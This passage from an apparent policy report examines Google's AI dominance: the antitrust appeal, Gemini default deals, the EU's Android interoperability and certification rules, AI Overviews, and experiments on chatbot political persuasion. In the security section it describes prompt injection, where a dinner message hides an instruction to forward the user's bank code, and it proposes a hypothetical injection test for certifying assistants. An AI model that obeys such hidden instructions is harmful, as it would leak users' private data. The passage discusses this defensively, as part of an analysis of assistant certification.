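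Critics say that letting Google pay for default status undermines much of what the other remedies do. Cooper, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* that a monopolist will always outbid a newcomer. Suppose a search monopoly earns $100 and two competing search engines would earn $30 each. The newcomer would pay up to $30 for a default that let it into the market. Google would pay up to $70 to keep it out, because that is how much it would lose if the newcomer got in. Their "Pay for Half" proposal would let Google pay for default status on only a fraction of devices, leaving the others for rivals to bid on.

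Cooper, Fletcher and colleagues point out that Google is also free to pay for Gemini's placement. Their bidding argument may apply with some force here, because a rival assistant that takes questions away from Google Search threatens Search's income as well as Gemini's. Google could therefore have reason to pay more for a phone's assistant button than Gemini would earn from it. But OpenAI is not a small newcomer, and its investors have been willing to fund large losses for growth.

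Both sides have appealed. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reports that Google filed its notice on 16 January and asked for the ruling to be put on hold during the appeal. The Justice Department and a group of states followed on 3 February (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google argues that it won "fair and square" by offering the better product.

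The government wants a ban on search payments. It argues that Mehta rejected one without deciding whether competition could recover without it, and that he gave too much weight to the harm a ban would do to phone and browser companies. MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026) also quotes the government's warning that "a competitive window may close" if Google can use its search profits to hold off generative AI.

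The appeals court does not appear to have heard argument yet. The two sides jointly asked for a date as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but the government wrote in its 21 October brief that argument was still unscheduled. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027, and until then Google can keep buying defaults under the terms Mehta set.

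### Where people find Gemini

Google has placed Gemini in its own products and in those of the two largest phone makers. These products differ in whether people can see that they are using Google's AI and whether they can replace it.

| Product | How people reach Gemini | Is Google's name visible? | Can the user change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Hold the power button on many phones, or say "Hey Google" | Yes | Yes, by choosing another assistant app in the settings |
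| Samsung Galaxy | Hold the side button, beginning with the S25 in 2025 | Yes in the Gemini app, less clearly in Samsung's own AI features | Yes for the button, but Samsung selects the models behind its own features |
| Chrome on computers | Click a button at the top of the window | Yes | Users can hide the button and open a rival in a tab or extension |
| Workspace | Use panels and writing tools in Gmail, Docs and other programs | Yes | Individuals can turn features off, and employers decide for their staff |
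| Siri | Ask Siri, whose new models Apple bases on Gemini | Siri carries Apple's name | Users can open another app, but Apple selects the model on which it builds Siri |

The Samsung deal most resembles Google's old search deals. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google executive, testified in April 2025 that Google had started paying Samsung that January to preinstall Gemini. Under the contract, which was to run for at least two years, Samsung would receive a fixed monthly payment for each device and a share of the app's advertising revenue. The side button on the Galaxy S25 opened Gemini instead of Bixby, the Samsung assistant it had opened on earlier models. A phone has only one such button, so the assistant assigned to it displaces the others, much as a default search engine does.

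Under Mehta's judgment, Google can keep paying Samsung but cannot demand that it shut out competitors. Samsung used some of that freedom in February 2026, when it said it would add an assistant from Perplexity, an AI search company, to its next Galaxy phones alongside Gemini.

Defaults work differently in Chrome and Workspace, where Gemini's advantage is that it is next to the email or document the person is already working on. People with a Gemini button in their browser can still open ChatGPT or another rival in a new tab. Since January 2025, Google has included Gemini in its business plans for Workspace, after previously charging extra for it. An employer that has already paid for Gemini has less reason to buy another assistant, and its employees may not get to choose.

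In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base its next foundation models on Gemini. These general models would support several AI features, including a more personal Siri. The American Economic Liberties Project argues that Google is using the tactic that built its search monopoly to dominate AI. The comparison fits Samsung better than Apple, because Apple pays Google for a component of Siri and presents the result as its own, whereas in search Google pays Apple to put Google's product where people will see and use it.

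A user who dislikes Siri's answers is likely to blame Apple, and cannot remove Google from Siri by changing a search or browser setting. But Apple said its AI features would keep running on its devices and its own servers. Apple can adjust Google's model and decide what instructions to give it, or buy from another company when the agreement ends. Google gains revenue and some influence through how it trains the model, but has much less control over Siri's answers than over those in the Gemini app.

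### How ChatGPT reached a billion people

A company can evidently win a huge audience for its AI without a default if its product is different enough. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users slightly ahead of Gemini without a phone operating system or a browser default. In 2022, the assistants that came with phones could set a timer or read out the weather, while ChatGPT could write an essay, and people could tell the difference within minutes. Almost everybody then heard about it through news coverage and word of mouth. ChatGPT hardly faced the obstacle that held Bing back in the experiment, where people had never tried Bing and assumed it was worse.

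Defaults would matter for a new company whose assistant was only slightly better than Gemini and ChatGPT. Few people would hear of it, and fewer would change the button on their phone to try it. The company's position would be closer to Neeva's than to OpenAI's. Even ChatGPT has had some placement. Apple has offered it inside Siri since December 2024, under its own name and as an option users can refuse.

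Gemini's growth is harder to interpret because the monthly totals don't show how many people used it because it was on a button and how many sought it out. The app's monthly users rose from 400 million in May 2025 to about 650 million that October, on the way to a billion. Some of the increase came after Samsung switched its phones' side button to Gemini. But Google's models also improved, and in August 2025 Google released an image-editing tool that spread quickly on social media and brought in many new users.

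Google and Samsung could probably tell whether the default took users from rivals or brought in new ones. They could compare how Gemini use changed among Galaxy owners when the button switched to Gemini with how it changed among owners of similar phones whose button stayed the same. If ChatGPT use fell among the Galaxy owners at the same time, the default was taking users from a rival. If it did not, Gemini was mostly attracting people who had used no assistant before.

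A rough comparison suggests that default placement has less effect for assistants than for search. Android runs on more than 3 billion active devices, while the Gemini app has a little over a billion monthly users, some of whom use iPhones or computers. Even allowing for old phones and people with several devices, many Android owners do not use the app in a given month. People need to search for things, so they use the default search engine, but they can ignore an assistant button.

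User counts also don't show how much people use each service, since someone who opens an assistant once by accident may count as a monthly user, just like someone who works with it all day. In June 2026, according to Comscore, ChatGPT handled about five prompts in the United States for every three that Gemini handled, although the two services had similar numbers of users worldwide that summer. This is what one would expect if defaults brought Gemini many occasional users, but the comparison is imperfect because the prompt figures cover only the United States and the user figures cover the world.

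Gemini has been gaining on ChatGPT, however, which in March 2025 received more than eight times as many queries a day, by Google's estimate. A default may lead people to ask an assistant a few casual questions, and they may then keep using it if the model is good.

### Whether search is a good guide to assistants

The search experiment treats a person's taste for each search engine as fixed, which is reasonable because Bing can answer a query well without using the person's earlier ones. An assistant that remembers someone's work, family and way of writing becomes more useful over time, while a rival starts without that information. Allcott and colleagues found that switching costs for search engines were negligible. They are probably larger for assistants, and should grow the longer a person uses one.

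An assistant's memory of past conversations gives people a reason to stay with the one they used first, which for many is ChatGPT. Someone who has spent two years telling ChatGPT about their business may be unlikely to switch just because their new Samsung phone defaults to Gemini. Default placement should help Gemini most with people who do not yet have a regular assistant, such as a teenager with a first phone or an older person who has never looked for an AI assistant.

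The researchers note that people probably learn about a search engine faster when they ask it harder questions, and people tend to bring harder questions to assistants. Someone who tries a better assistant for an afternoon may notice the improvement sooner than someone who uses Bing to find their bank's website. Mistaken beliefs about rival assistants should therefore fade sooner than those about rival search engines, provided that people try a rival at all.

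People may also divide their questions among several assistants. Few do this in search, where only 6.6% of participants made more than a tenth of their searches outside their default engine. But a person could easily use ChatGPT for a long report and Gemini, through the phone's button, to ask when the polls close. Gemini would then get a small share of that person's time but a large share of their quick factual questions, including some about politics.

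Memory would also complicate the remedy that worked best in the researchers' simulations, which was to make Bing the default at first and ask people to choose only after they had used it for a while. Google's share fell by 15 points, and users were no worse off on average. If a regulator tried this with assistants, people would choose after weeks of teaching one assistant about themselves, which would give them a reason to stay unrelated to which was better. They could choose as freely as the search users did only if they could take that history with them.

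## Android's control over what rival assistants can do

On an Android phone, another assistant may be able to do less than Gemini, even if the user has moved their history to it. An assistant needs little more than a screen and an internet connection to answer questions, but to carry out tasks it has to work inside other apps, and the operating system determines which software may do that.

### Booking a taxi from a chat message

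*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes four things an assistant needs from a phone. The user must be able to call it up, and it must be able to see what the user is doing, act in other apps and run on the device. For example, if a friend writes "Dinner at eight at Casa Lola?" in a chat app and the user, who is cooking, wants a taxi, the assistant must be able to read the message and book the ride in a taxi app.

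A user can start Gemini from across the room by saying "Hey Google." A low-power chip in the phone detects that phrase even when the screen is off, and Google doesn't let other developers use the chip this way. A long press on the home button also opens Google's tools and gives them access to what is on the screen. To reach a rival assistant, the user has to pick up the phone and open its app, or make it the default assistant in advance and hold the power button.

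Gemini can then read the message and look for the restaurant's address in AppSearch, a shared index on the phone that holds data from many of the user's apps. According to Scott Morton, Android ties access to AppSearch to the role of default assistant, which only one assistant can hold at a time. Any other assistant receives nothing until the user copies the message into it or takes a screenshot.

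Android offers assistants two ways to book a taxi. App Functions lets the taxi company list tasks, such as "book a ride", that an assistant can carry out directly. Computer Control lets the assistant operate the taxi app much as a person would, tapping buttons in a separate window while the user does something else. Google has reserved both for its own services. A rival assistant can recommend when to leave, but the user has to open the taxi app and type in the address.

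Finally, the assistant has to keep working after the user returns to the chat, and it works faster if part of the model runs on the phone. Scott Morton writes that Google keeps Gemini Nano, the small model built into many Android phones, for its own services, but the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* says outside developers can already use it, without a guarantee of equal performance. Rivals probably lose least at this step, because they can run their models on their own servers, though this is somewhat slower and less private.

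A rival could partly bypass the phone by connecting its servers to the taxi company's. But it would need an agreement with each company whose service its users might want, and it still could not read the friend's message.

Google argues in its defence that rivals already do well on Android. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who run Android's security and privacy work at Google, write in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android phones every day. They add that phone makers can give deeper access to assistants they have vetted, so Google is not the only company that can grant it. However, an assistant that people install themselves has no phone maker to grant it that access, and most new assistants would start out that way.

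### What the Commission ordered

The Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on large platforms, requires a gatekeeper to let other companies' services use the same operating-system features as its own, free of charge. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission adopted a specification decision that explains how this applies to AI on Android, along with another on Google's search data. About 60% of European mobile users have Android devices.

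The American technology think tank ITIF objected to the draft in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), arguing that AI services are a separate market from operating systems. The wording of the law favours the Commission here, since it compares the access a gatekeeper gives its own services with the access it gives everyone else's, whatever market they are in.

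The decision covers 11 features. For five of them, Google may require a rival to obtain a certificate first.

| What the assistant needs | Feature | What a rival could do with it | May Google require a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be called up | Long press on the home button or navigation bar | Open on top of the chat and see the screen | No |
| To be called up | Always-on voice activation | Respond to its own wake phrase with the screen off | No |
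| To see context | Central access to app data on the phone | Find the restaurant's address in another app | Yes |
| To see context | Context-aware intelligence | Suggest a taxi before the user asks | Yes |
| To see context | Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| To act | Structured on-device integration | Use a booking function that the taxi app offers | Yes |
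| To act | Screen automation | Operate the taxi app in a separate window | Yes |
| To act | System integration | Change settings such as Bluetooth or "do not disturb" | Yes |
| To run on the device | System-level on-device models | Use Gemini Nano on the same terms as Google's services | No |
| To run on the device | On-device model implementation | Install its own model and share it with other apps | No |
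| To run on the device | Background execution | Finish the booking while the user does something else | No |

*Keeping the Gate* (2026), an article on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog, counts 12 features instead of 11 because it lists access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Maps, separately. The Commission's April draft, which had 13 features, did the same, but the Commission now treats that access as part of structured on-device integration. Both counts leave out a feature from the draft that would have let any app contribute to Android's proactive suggestions. The final decision has no separate heading for this feature, though a rival can still make its own suggestions through context-aware intelligence.

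Google must open the features, including voice activation for a rival's own wake phrase, in Android 18 and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. The only exception is letting several assistants listen at once, each for a different phrase, which can wait for Android 19 and a deadline of 1 August 2028. The Commission's draft had set 1 January 2027 for many of the features, so Gemini may keep its advantage in most of them for up to seven months longer than first proposed.

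Google must not make access depend on a rival being the default assistant or add unnecessary steps for users. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must give rivals access at the same time as its own services. But phone makers may still sell the default position and choose which apps to preinstall, so Google can keep paying Samsung for Gemini's place on its phones.

The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says that the decision is binding but that this kind of proceeding cannot end in a fine. The Commission would have to open a separate non-compliance investigation to fine Google for disobeying the decision. Google challenged both July decisions at the EU's General Court on 28 September, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026).

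### The features that need a certificate

The restricted features are useful for the same reasons they are dangerous. Central access to app data would help an assistant find a restaurant's address, but the same search could turn up a medical appointment. Context-aware intelligence has to track the phone's screen contents and location to offer a taxi at the right moment.

Structured integration is more limited because an app's developer, such as a taxi company, chooses which tasks to offer. But it also covers Gmail, Messages and the phone app, so a faulty assistant could write to the user's employer. Screen automation lets an assistant work in apps whose developers never prepared for it, which makes it the most flexible of the five and probably the hardest to supervise. System integration lets an assistant change the phone's settings. Dimming the screen is harmless, but silencing notifications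 could hide a bank's warning.

Google has to publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also begin accepting applications. Each assessment may take up to four weeks. If assessments took the full four weeks, a rival that applied on the first day and failed would have time for only two more before August, even if it fixed every fault immediately. Both Google and independent bodies can issue certificates.

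The Wolters Kluwer article argues that this gives Google back some of the control the Commission set out to remove. The restricted features are almost exactly the ones that matter most to a competing assistant. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. It may also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm to users. The article points out that the decision does not specify how strong the evidence must be, and that Google's existing system for disabling apps has a record of false alarms.

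Some of the conditions are also vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which strict and lenient examiners could interpret very differently. Scott Morton notes that the draft already let Google apply eligibility criteria. The final decision adds the certificates.

The Commission had taken a harder line with Apple in its March 2025 decision on connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. It said that a gatekeeper could not decide which outside developers should benefit. It also said that a gatekeeper could not refuse a developer for lack of trust, since nobody else could verify that reason. An assistant that malfunctions inside a banking app can do more harm than faulty headphones, though, because it can empty an account. The Wolters Kluwer article says the Commission probably had this difference in mind, but still describes the two decisions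 as inconsistent.

Outsiders will also have trouble seeing how Google applies the rules. The draft required public versions of all Google's progress reports, but the final decision automatically requires one only for the last report on each feature. In several places, the final decision also replaces a duty to provide a particular programming interface with a duty to achieve an equivalent result. Any developer can test whether a documented interface works, but checking whether a rival gets results equivalent to Gemini's requires comparing the two assistants over many tasks, and the Commission has limited staff for that.

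### Google's security argument

Google's objection is nearly the opposite, that the decision leaves too many ways around the restrictions on access. Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that outside certifiers could approve an assistant without Google's oversight, and that users must have a way to bypass certification altogether, which scammers could talk them into using. They also object that any app, certified or not, could ask for continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen.

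The complaint about certifiers seems overstated, since Google approves them and can revoke certificates, though it may not get to review each certification beforehand. The bypass is a more serious problem for both sides. An easy bypass lets a rival that fails certification still reach people who want it, but it also lets criminals reach people. Making it hard to use protects people from fraud but does little for competition. The decision leaves this open, and much will depend on how many warnings and delays Google adds.

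Oddly, a rival may need a certificate to change the phone's Bluetooth setting but not to receive live sound from its microphone. The Commission answers that rivals will face the same conditions for consent and awareness as Google. But consent protects people less when an assistant asks for it constantly, because someone who has approved twenty steps of a task may not read the next request.

AI assistants are also exposed to a risk that ordinary apps do not have, called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the assistant will read. For example, a message about dinner could contain text telling the assistant to forward the user's latest bank code. A rival assistant with access to other apps might carry out the instruction, but so might Gemini, which reads the same message. This is a good reason to test every assistant that can take actions, including Google's.

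Kleidermacher and Liderman support their case with fraud figures, including an estimate that people worldwide lost $442 billion to scams in one year. These figures show that phones are attractive targets, but not how much worse the problem would become if more assistants had system access. Twelve security specialists signed the post. Several work for product testing and certification companies, which might earn money from a stricter scheme.

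Apple (2026) made similar objections to the draft, including that voice activation could cause accidental recordings. Its agreement is weaker support for these objections than it might seem, because the same law requires Apple to open the iPhone's operating system.

### Telling a security refusal from a self-serving one

A refusal that benefits Google can still be justified, so Google's commercial interest does not prove bad faith. A more useful test is whether Google would have refused its own product on the same evidence.

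In a hypothetical test, an independent laboratory sends each assistant 1,000 messages containing hidden instructions. If a rival obeys 300 of them and Gemini obeys 20, Google has a good reason to refuse the rival access. If the rival obeys only 22, the difference could easily be chance, and a refusal would look self-serving unless Gemini lost its access too. Google would have to set the pass mark before seeing the results, and the laboratory would have to keep the messages secret so that nobody could train an assistant to pass.

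Google's reasons for refusing a certificate should also matter. If Google describes a fault precisely enough to reproduce, the developer can fix it, and an honest examiner would then grant the certificate. A refusal deserves more suspicion if it cites only the developer's general reliability, or if Google gives a new reason each time the developer fixes the last problem.

Suspensions are harder to judge, because Google may have to act within hours to prevent harm. Outsiders could still check afterwards whether it suspended only the dangerous feature or the whole assistant, how soon it showed the developer its evidence, and whether it had treated a comparable fault in Gemini the same way. If suspensions fell mostly on strong competitors, perhaps just as they launched something new, that would suggest Google was acting in its own interest, since honest mistakes should affect obscure assistants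 as often as popular ones. But with only a handful of certified assistants, such a pattern could take years to become clear.

### Verification of developers

Google is also changing the conditions for installing any app. Android users have long been able to install software from outside Google's store (sideloading). Under a programme Google announced in August 2025, developers must verify their identity before people can install their apps in the usual way on certified Android devices, meaning those with Google's services.

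The rule took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The rest of the world follows from January 2027. The rule covers apps in Google's Play Store, Samsung's Galaxy Store and several other phone makers' stores (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). According to Pogorelec (2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*), it will eventually apply wherever people get their apps.

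People can still install an app from an unverified developer, but it takes effort. *Google's new Android sideloading rules are live* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes the "advanced flow", in which the user turns on a hidden menu of developer options, restarts the phone, waits 24 hours and then confirms the choice. People can also use ADB, a tool for developers, or replace the phone's software with a version of Android such as GrapheneOS. Apps from unverified developers that were installed before the rule took effect still work, but updating them requires one of these methods.

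The wait improves security because a phone scammer can no longer talk someone into installing a malicious app during the call. It also deters honest users, and a small developer may lose most of them if trying an app takes a day.

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the programme, objects that developers must pay Google a fee, accept its terms, show government identification, prove they hold the private key that signs their apps, and list every app they publish. The campaign argues that people bought Android phones on the promise they could run whatever they liked. It also quotes F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, as calling the programme an "existential threat". The advanced flow is an opt-out, contrary to the campaign's home page, which says there will be none. But it would not save a catalogue like F-Droid if few people complete it, because F-Droid relies on people being able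 to install and update many small apps easily.

### Which agents can act for a citizen

An assistant that can operate other apps can act with its user's authority to write to an official, sign a petition or request a postal ballot. Whoever decides which assistants may operate apps on a phone therefore influences what the phone's owner can delegate, and to which assistants.

Suppose a tenants' union wants to offer its members an assistant that finds a landlord's old messages, compares them with the lease and files a complaint through the city's app. From January, the union will have to verify its identity with Google or ask its members to go through the 24-hour procedure. In Europe, from August, the assistant may also need a certificate to search the messages and fill in the complaint. To get one, the union may have to show that it keeps up with new AI vulnerabilities and has procedures for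 monitoring its assistant's defences. A tenants' union probably can't hire a department to do that, as OpenAI can. Even if Google applies the rules fairly, people could be left to choose among the assistants of a few large companies.

Verification creates a different problem for developers who have reason to stay anonymous. Someone who writes an app for protesters would have to give Google a name and an identity document, or accept that few people will install it. Google has removed apps that governments disliked from its store. If it withdrew a developer's verification, that person's apps would presumably become hard to install from anywhere else.

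There is good evidence that Google has used its control over Android to favour its own AI. In April 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* that Google "largely reserves" for its own services the ability to act in other apps. There is no public evidence that Google has excluded an assistant for political reasons.

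The July decision could also lead to fewer agents for everyone. *European Commission* (2026), from the technology blog Daring Fireball, suggests that Google might remove Gemini's special access in the EU and leave every assistant with the powers of an ordinary app. Apple has already held back its new version of Siri in Europe, citing the same law. Google would then have no advantage over rivals on European phones, but the tenant would have to file the complaint by hand.

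Outside Europe, Google and the phone makers still decide which assistants get system access. Scott Morton writes that the United States has no comparable law and that an antitrust case would take many years, by which time Gemini might already dominate. She expects countries such as Australia, Brazil, Japan and South Korea to consider following the EU.

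## Control over the information users are shown

Most people encounter Google's AI on the search page, whichever assistant they have on their phones. For more than two decades, Google Search returned a ranked list of links, and Google influenced what people read mainly through the order of the links. It could put an article on the third page of results, where few people would open it, but it could not change what the article said. An AI Overview puts a few sentences written by Gemini above the links, and many people read only those sentences.

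### From ranking links to writing an answer

Suppose a voter asks Google what a school funding measure would change, and the measure would cost the average homeowner $120 a year, pay for 40 teachers and expire after six years. If Google showed only links, it could rank the teachers' union above the taxpayers' association, but the voter would still see both names and could open both pages.

Google's software selects the pages that its AI summaries draw on, and these need not be the ones it ranks highest. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending American searches through Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Almost 30% of the sites cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Someone who distrusts a summary and checks the links below it may never see the pages it drew on.

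The wording of a summary also affects how readers see a tax measure. "$10 a month" sounds smaller than "$120 a year", though the amounts are the same. A summary that omits the measure's expiry date makes the tax look permanent without including anything false. When Google only ranked links, it could place an article that mentioned the date lower in the results, but it could not remove the date from the article.

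Google can also choose not to show a summary. It says it withholds overviews on some sensitive or fast-moving topics, but it does not publish its criteria. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 7.5% of political searches, compared with 13.7% of all searches and 26.6% of health searches, although health is about as sensitive a topic. Showing fewer political summaries gives Google fewer chances to slant them. But withholding summaries can also favour one side, for example if Google summarises one candidate's record and not the other's.

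### How often Google answers

Ramzanali and Thayer's figure for the share of searches showing AI Overviews in May 2026, more than 43%, comes from the web analytics firm Similarweb. Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (2026) attributes it to the firm's 2026 report on generative AI, which put the share at 15% a year earlier. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* gives Similarweb's estimate as nearly four in ten US searches, so "about 40%" is safer than 43%.

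A separate study, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), found a similar rate. It recorded the searches ordinary Americans made on their own computers, and about 42% showed an AI Overview. Other samples give very different results. For example, EMARKETER's *Post-purchase searches top Google AI Overview rates across the funnel* reports a much higher rate from Peec AI, a firm that tracks how visible brands are in AI search.

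| Searches examined | Date | Share with an AI Overview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb's estimate for Google searches | May 2026 | 43% | Shopifreaks |
| Searches by American desktop users in an experiment | January–February 2026 | About 42% | Agarwal and Sen |
| Trending American searches, all topics | March–April 2026 | 13.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Trending American searches about politics | March–April 2026 | 7.5% | Xu and colleagues |
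| More than 500,000 commercial searches | April 2026 | 86.7% | EMARKETER |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of search. Three-quarters of the trending searches had three words or fewer, and short phrases seldom produce an overview. Searches phrased as questions produced one 65% of the time. The voter's question about the school measure starts with "what", and 61% of questions starting with that word got an overview. The rate for full political questions could therefore be well above 7.5%, though Google's caution about politics probably keeps it below the average for questions.

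### Who reads past the summary

In 2025, the Pew Research Center studied the browsing records of 900 American adults. People clicked an ordinary link on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one (Radsch, 2026, *No Cure Without Evidence?*). Google disputed the method. The two kinds of page answered different searches, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Summaries appeared on 8% of Pew's one- and two-word searches and on 53% of those with ten words or more (Fortune, 2025). People may click less after long questions whether or not there is a summary.

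Agarwal and Sen solved this problem by hiding the overviews from a randomly chosen group of users. They recruited 1,065 American adults who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension hid every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It left Google unchanged for a second group and sent a third to AI Mode for every search.

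On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked through to an average of 0.62 websites when the extension hid the overview and 0.37 when it was shown, a fall of about 40%. Without the overview, 54% of these searches ended without a visit to any website, compared with 73% when it was shown. On searches that triggered no overview, the group whose overviews were hidden and the group whose overviews were shown behaved alike, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

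Publishers are most affected by the 19 searches in every 100 that lost their only click, but all 73 matter for political capacity, because all of those people relied on what Google's page showed them. The links inside an overview do little to change this, since they accounted for only about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data.

People who no longer saw overviews were just as satisfied with their searches, but many of those sent to AI Mode dropped out or installed workarounds to get the usual results back. Users evidently resist format changes they dislike, as the competition view predicts.

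The experiment did not cover phones, and its two weeks were too short to show what happens to websites that lose visitors. Xu and colleagues found advertising on at least half of the pages that overviews cite, and on 37% of those cited on politics. If a local newspaper loses its advertising income and stops covering the school board, Google and others will have no coverage of the board from that newspaper to summarise.

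### Experiments on ranking

Most claims that Google could swing an election go back to a paper from 2015, when search results were still lists of links. In *The search engine manipulation effect*, Epstein and Robertson gave 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India a mock search engine and varied the order of its results. In the largest American experiment, 2,100 people read about two candidates in Australia's 2010 election. They could all reach the same 30 pages, but some saw pages favouring Julia Gillard at the top, while others saw pages favouring Tony Abbott there.

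The number who said they would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 37%, so for every 100 people who preferred that candidate before searching, 137 did afterwards. Among 2,150 Indians during India's 2014 election, the rise was only about 11%. Indian voters already knew their candidates, while most Americans had probably never thought about Gillard or Abbott.

Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues replicated the American result in 2017, finding a shift of 39%. A warning that the results were biased cut the shift to 22%, and a more detailed warning to 14%. Draws and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce the effect in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They gave people a balanced set of results on debated topics, changed only the order, and found no difference in how far opinions moved. Their exploratory analysis suggested that people adopted whichever view was more common among the pages they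 examined.

If Draws and colleagues are right, the old experiments exaggerate how much the order of results influences people, but not how much the selection of what they read does. A search engine can only make it likely that someone reads three pages on the same side, while an AI Overview determines what the reader gets from all of its sources at once. In both sets of experiments, people searched once on an artificial page and answered questions soon afterwards, without the advertisements, arguments and news of a real campaign.

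### Experiments on conversation

The evidence on AI that argues with people is newer and much larger. Two papers appeared on 4 December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. Hause Lin and colleagues, in the *Nature* paper, had people exchange messages with a chatbot that argued for one candidate in a national election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the results on a 100-point scale of support. Among about 2,300 Americans, a bot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and a bot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters moved by about 10 points.

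The experiment closest to the school measure concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that effects there also reached double digits. Voters tend to know less about a ballot measure than about a presidential candidate and have no party label to guide them, so a single source of information can have more influence.

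*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examined why such conversations work. It tested 19 models, none of them Gemini, on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations with adults in Britain. Telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Tailoring arguments to personal information added less than half a point. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

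People in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. In Britain, the researchers paid participants, who spent an average of nine minutes discussing an issue they had not chosen, which few voters would do unprompted.

Findings also differ on how chatbots compare with ordinary campaigning. Waldron describes the Harris bot's effect as roughly four times that of traditional advertisements tested in earlier elections. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a direct comparison, in which people either talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the video across three issues, and the video did slightly better on one of the two measures. A chatbot may be about as persuasive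 as a good advertisement that somebody actually watches.

Google's advantage in persuasion is its existing audience, not its persuasive skill. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model that anyone can download and added software that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could do the same, but it would then have to find people willing to talk to its bot.

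### A calculation for 10 million voters

How many votes could a slanted AI change? A rough estimate multiplies five numbers:

voters × share who ask × share who start out opposed × share who switch × part that lasts

Suppose that 10 million people vote, that 10% of them ask Google's AI about the election, and that the race is even. Half of the 1 million who ask would then start out against the candidate the AI's answers favour, leaving 500,000 people who could switch.

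In the election experiments, about one in 25 American respondents changed the vote they said they would cast, as did about one in ten in Canada and Poland, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP. A third of the American effect remained after a month. At the American rates, 20,000 people switch and 6,667 still favor the other candidate a month later. Each of those 6,667 moves a vote from one candidate to the other, so the gap between the candidates changes by 13,333 votes, or 0.13 percentage points.

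| Case | Share who ask (assumed) | Share of opponents who switch | Part that lasts | Change in the gap | In points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak slant, few users | 2% | 1% (assumed) | One-third | 667 votes | 0.007 |
| Base case | 10% | 4% | One-third | 13,333 votes | 0.13 |
| Base case on the eve of the vote | 10% | 4% | All (assumed) | 40,000 votes | 0.40 |
| Many users, Canadian and Polish effect | 30% | 10% | One-third (assumed) | 100,000 votes | 1.00 |

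George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of almost 6 million, equivalent to about 900 out of 10 million. The base case would have reversed that result, but the weak slant would not. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 0.24 points, a margin that only the last two cases would have overturned. Poland's 2025 presidential election was decided by 1.8 points, which is too large a margin for even the last case to overturn.

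All four cases assume that everyone who asks gets the slanted version and that nothing else in the campaign cancels it out. The least certain input is the share of people who switch, because it comes from conversations with a bot that openly took sides. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from an AI was about two-thirds as persuasive as a conversation, and an AI Overview is more like the message. But those messages argued a case, and a summary that only left out an expiry date might have much less effect.

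On the other hand, people may be less guarded when they don't expect persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people found a model less persuasive once they had reason to think it was biased. Xu and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries changed people's attitudes and support for policies. So hidden slant has some effect, but nobody can yet reliably estimate its size in a real election.

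Anyone inside Google who wanted to change an election result would also have to act before knowing how close the vote would be. In most elections, they would risk exposure for a shift too small to change the outcome.

### How accurate and how balanced the answers are

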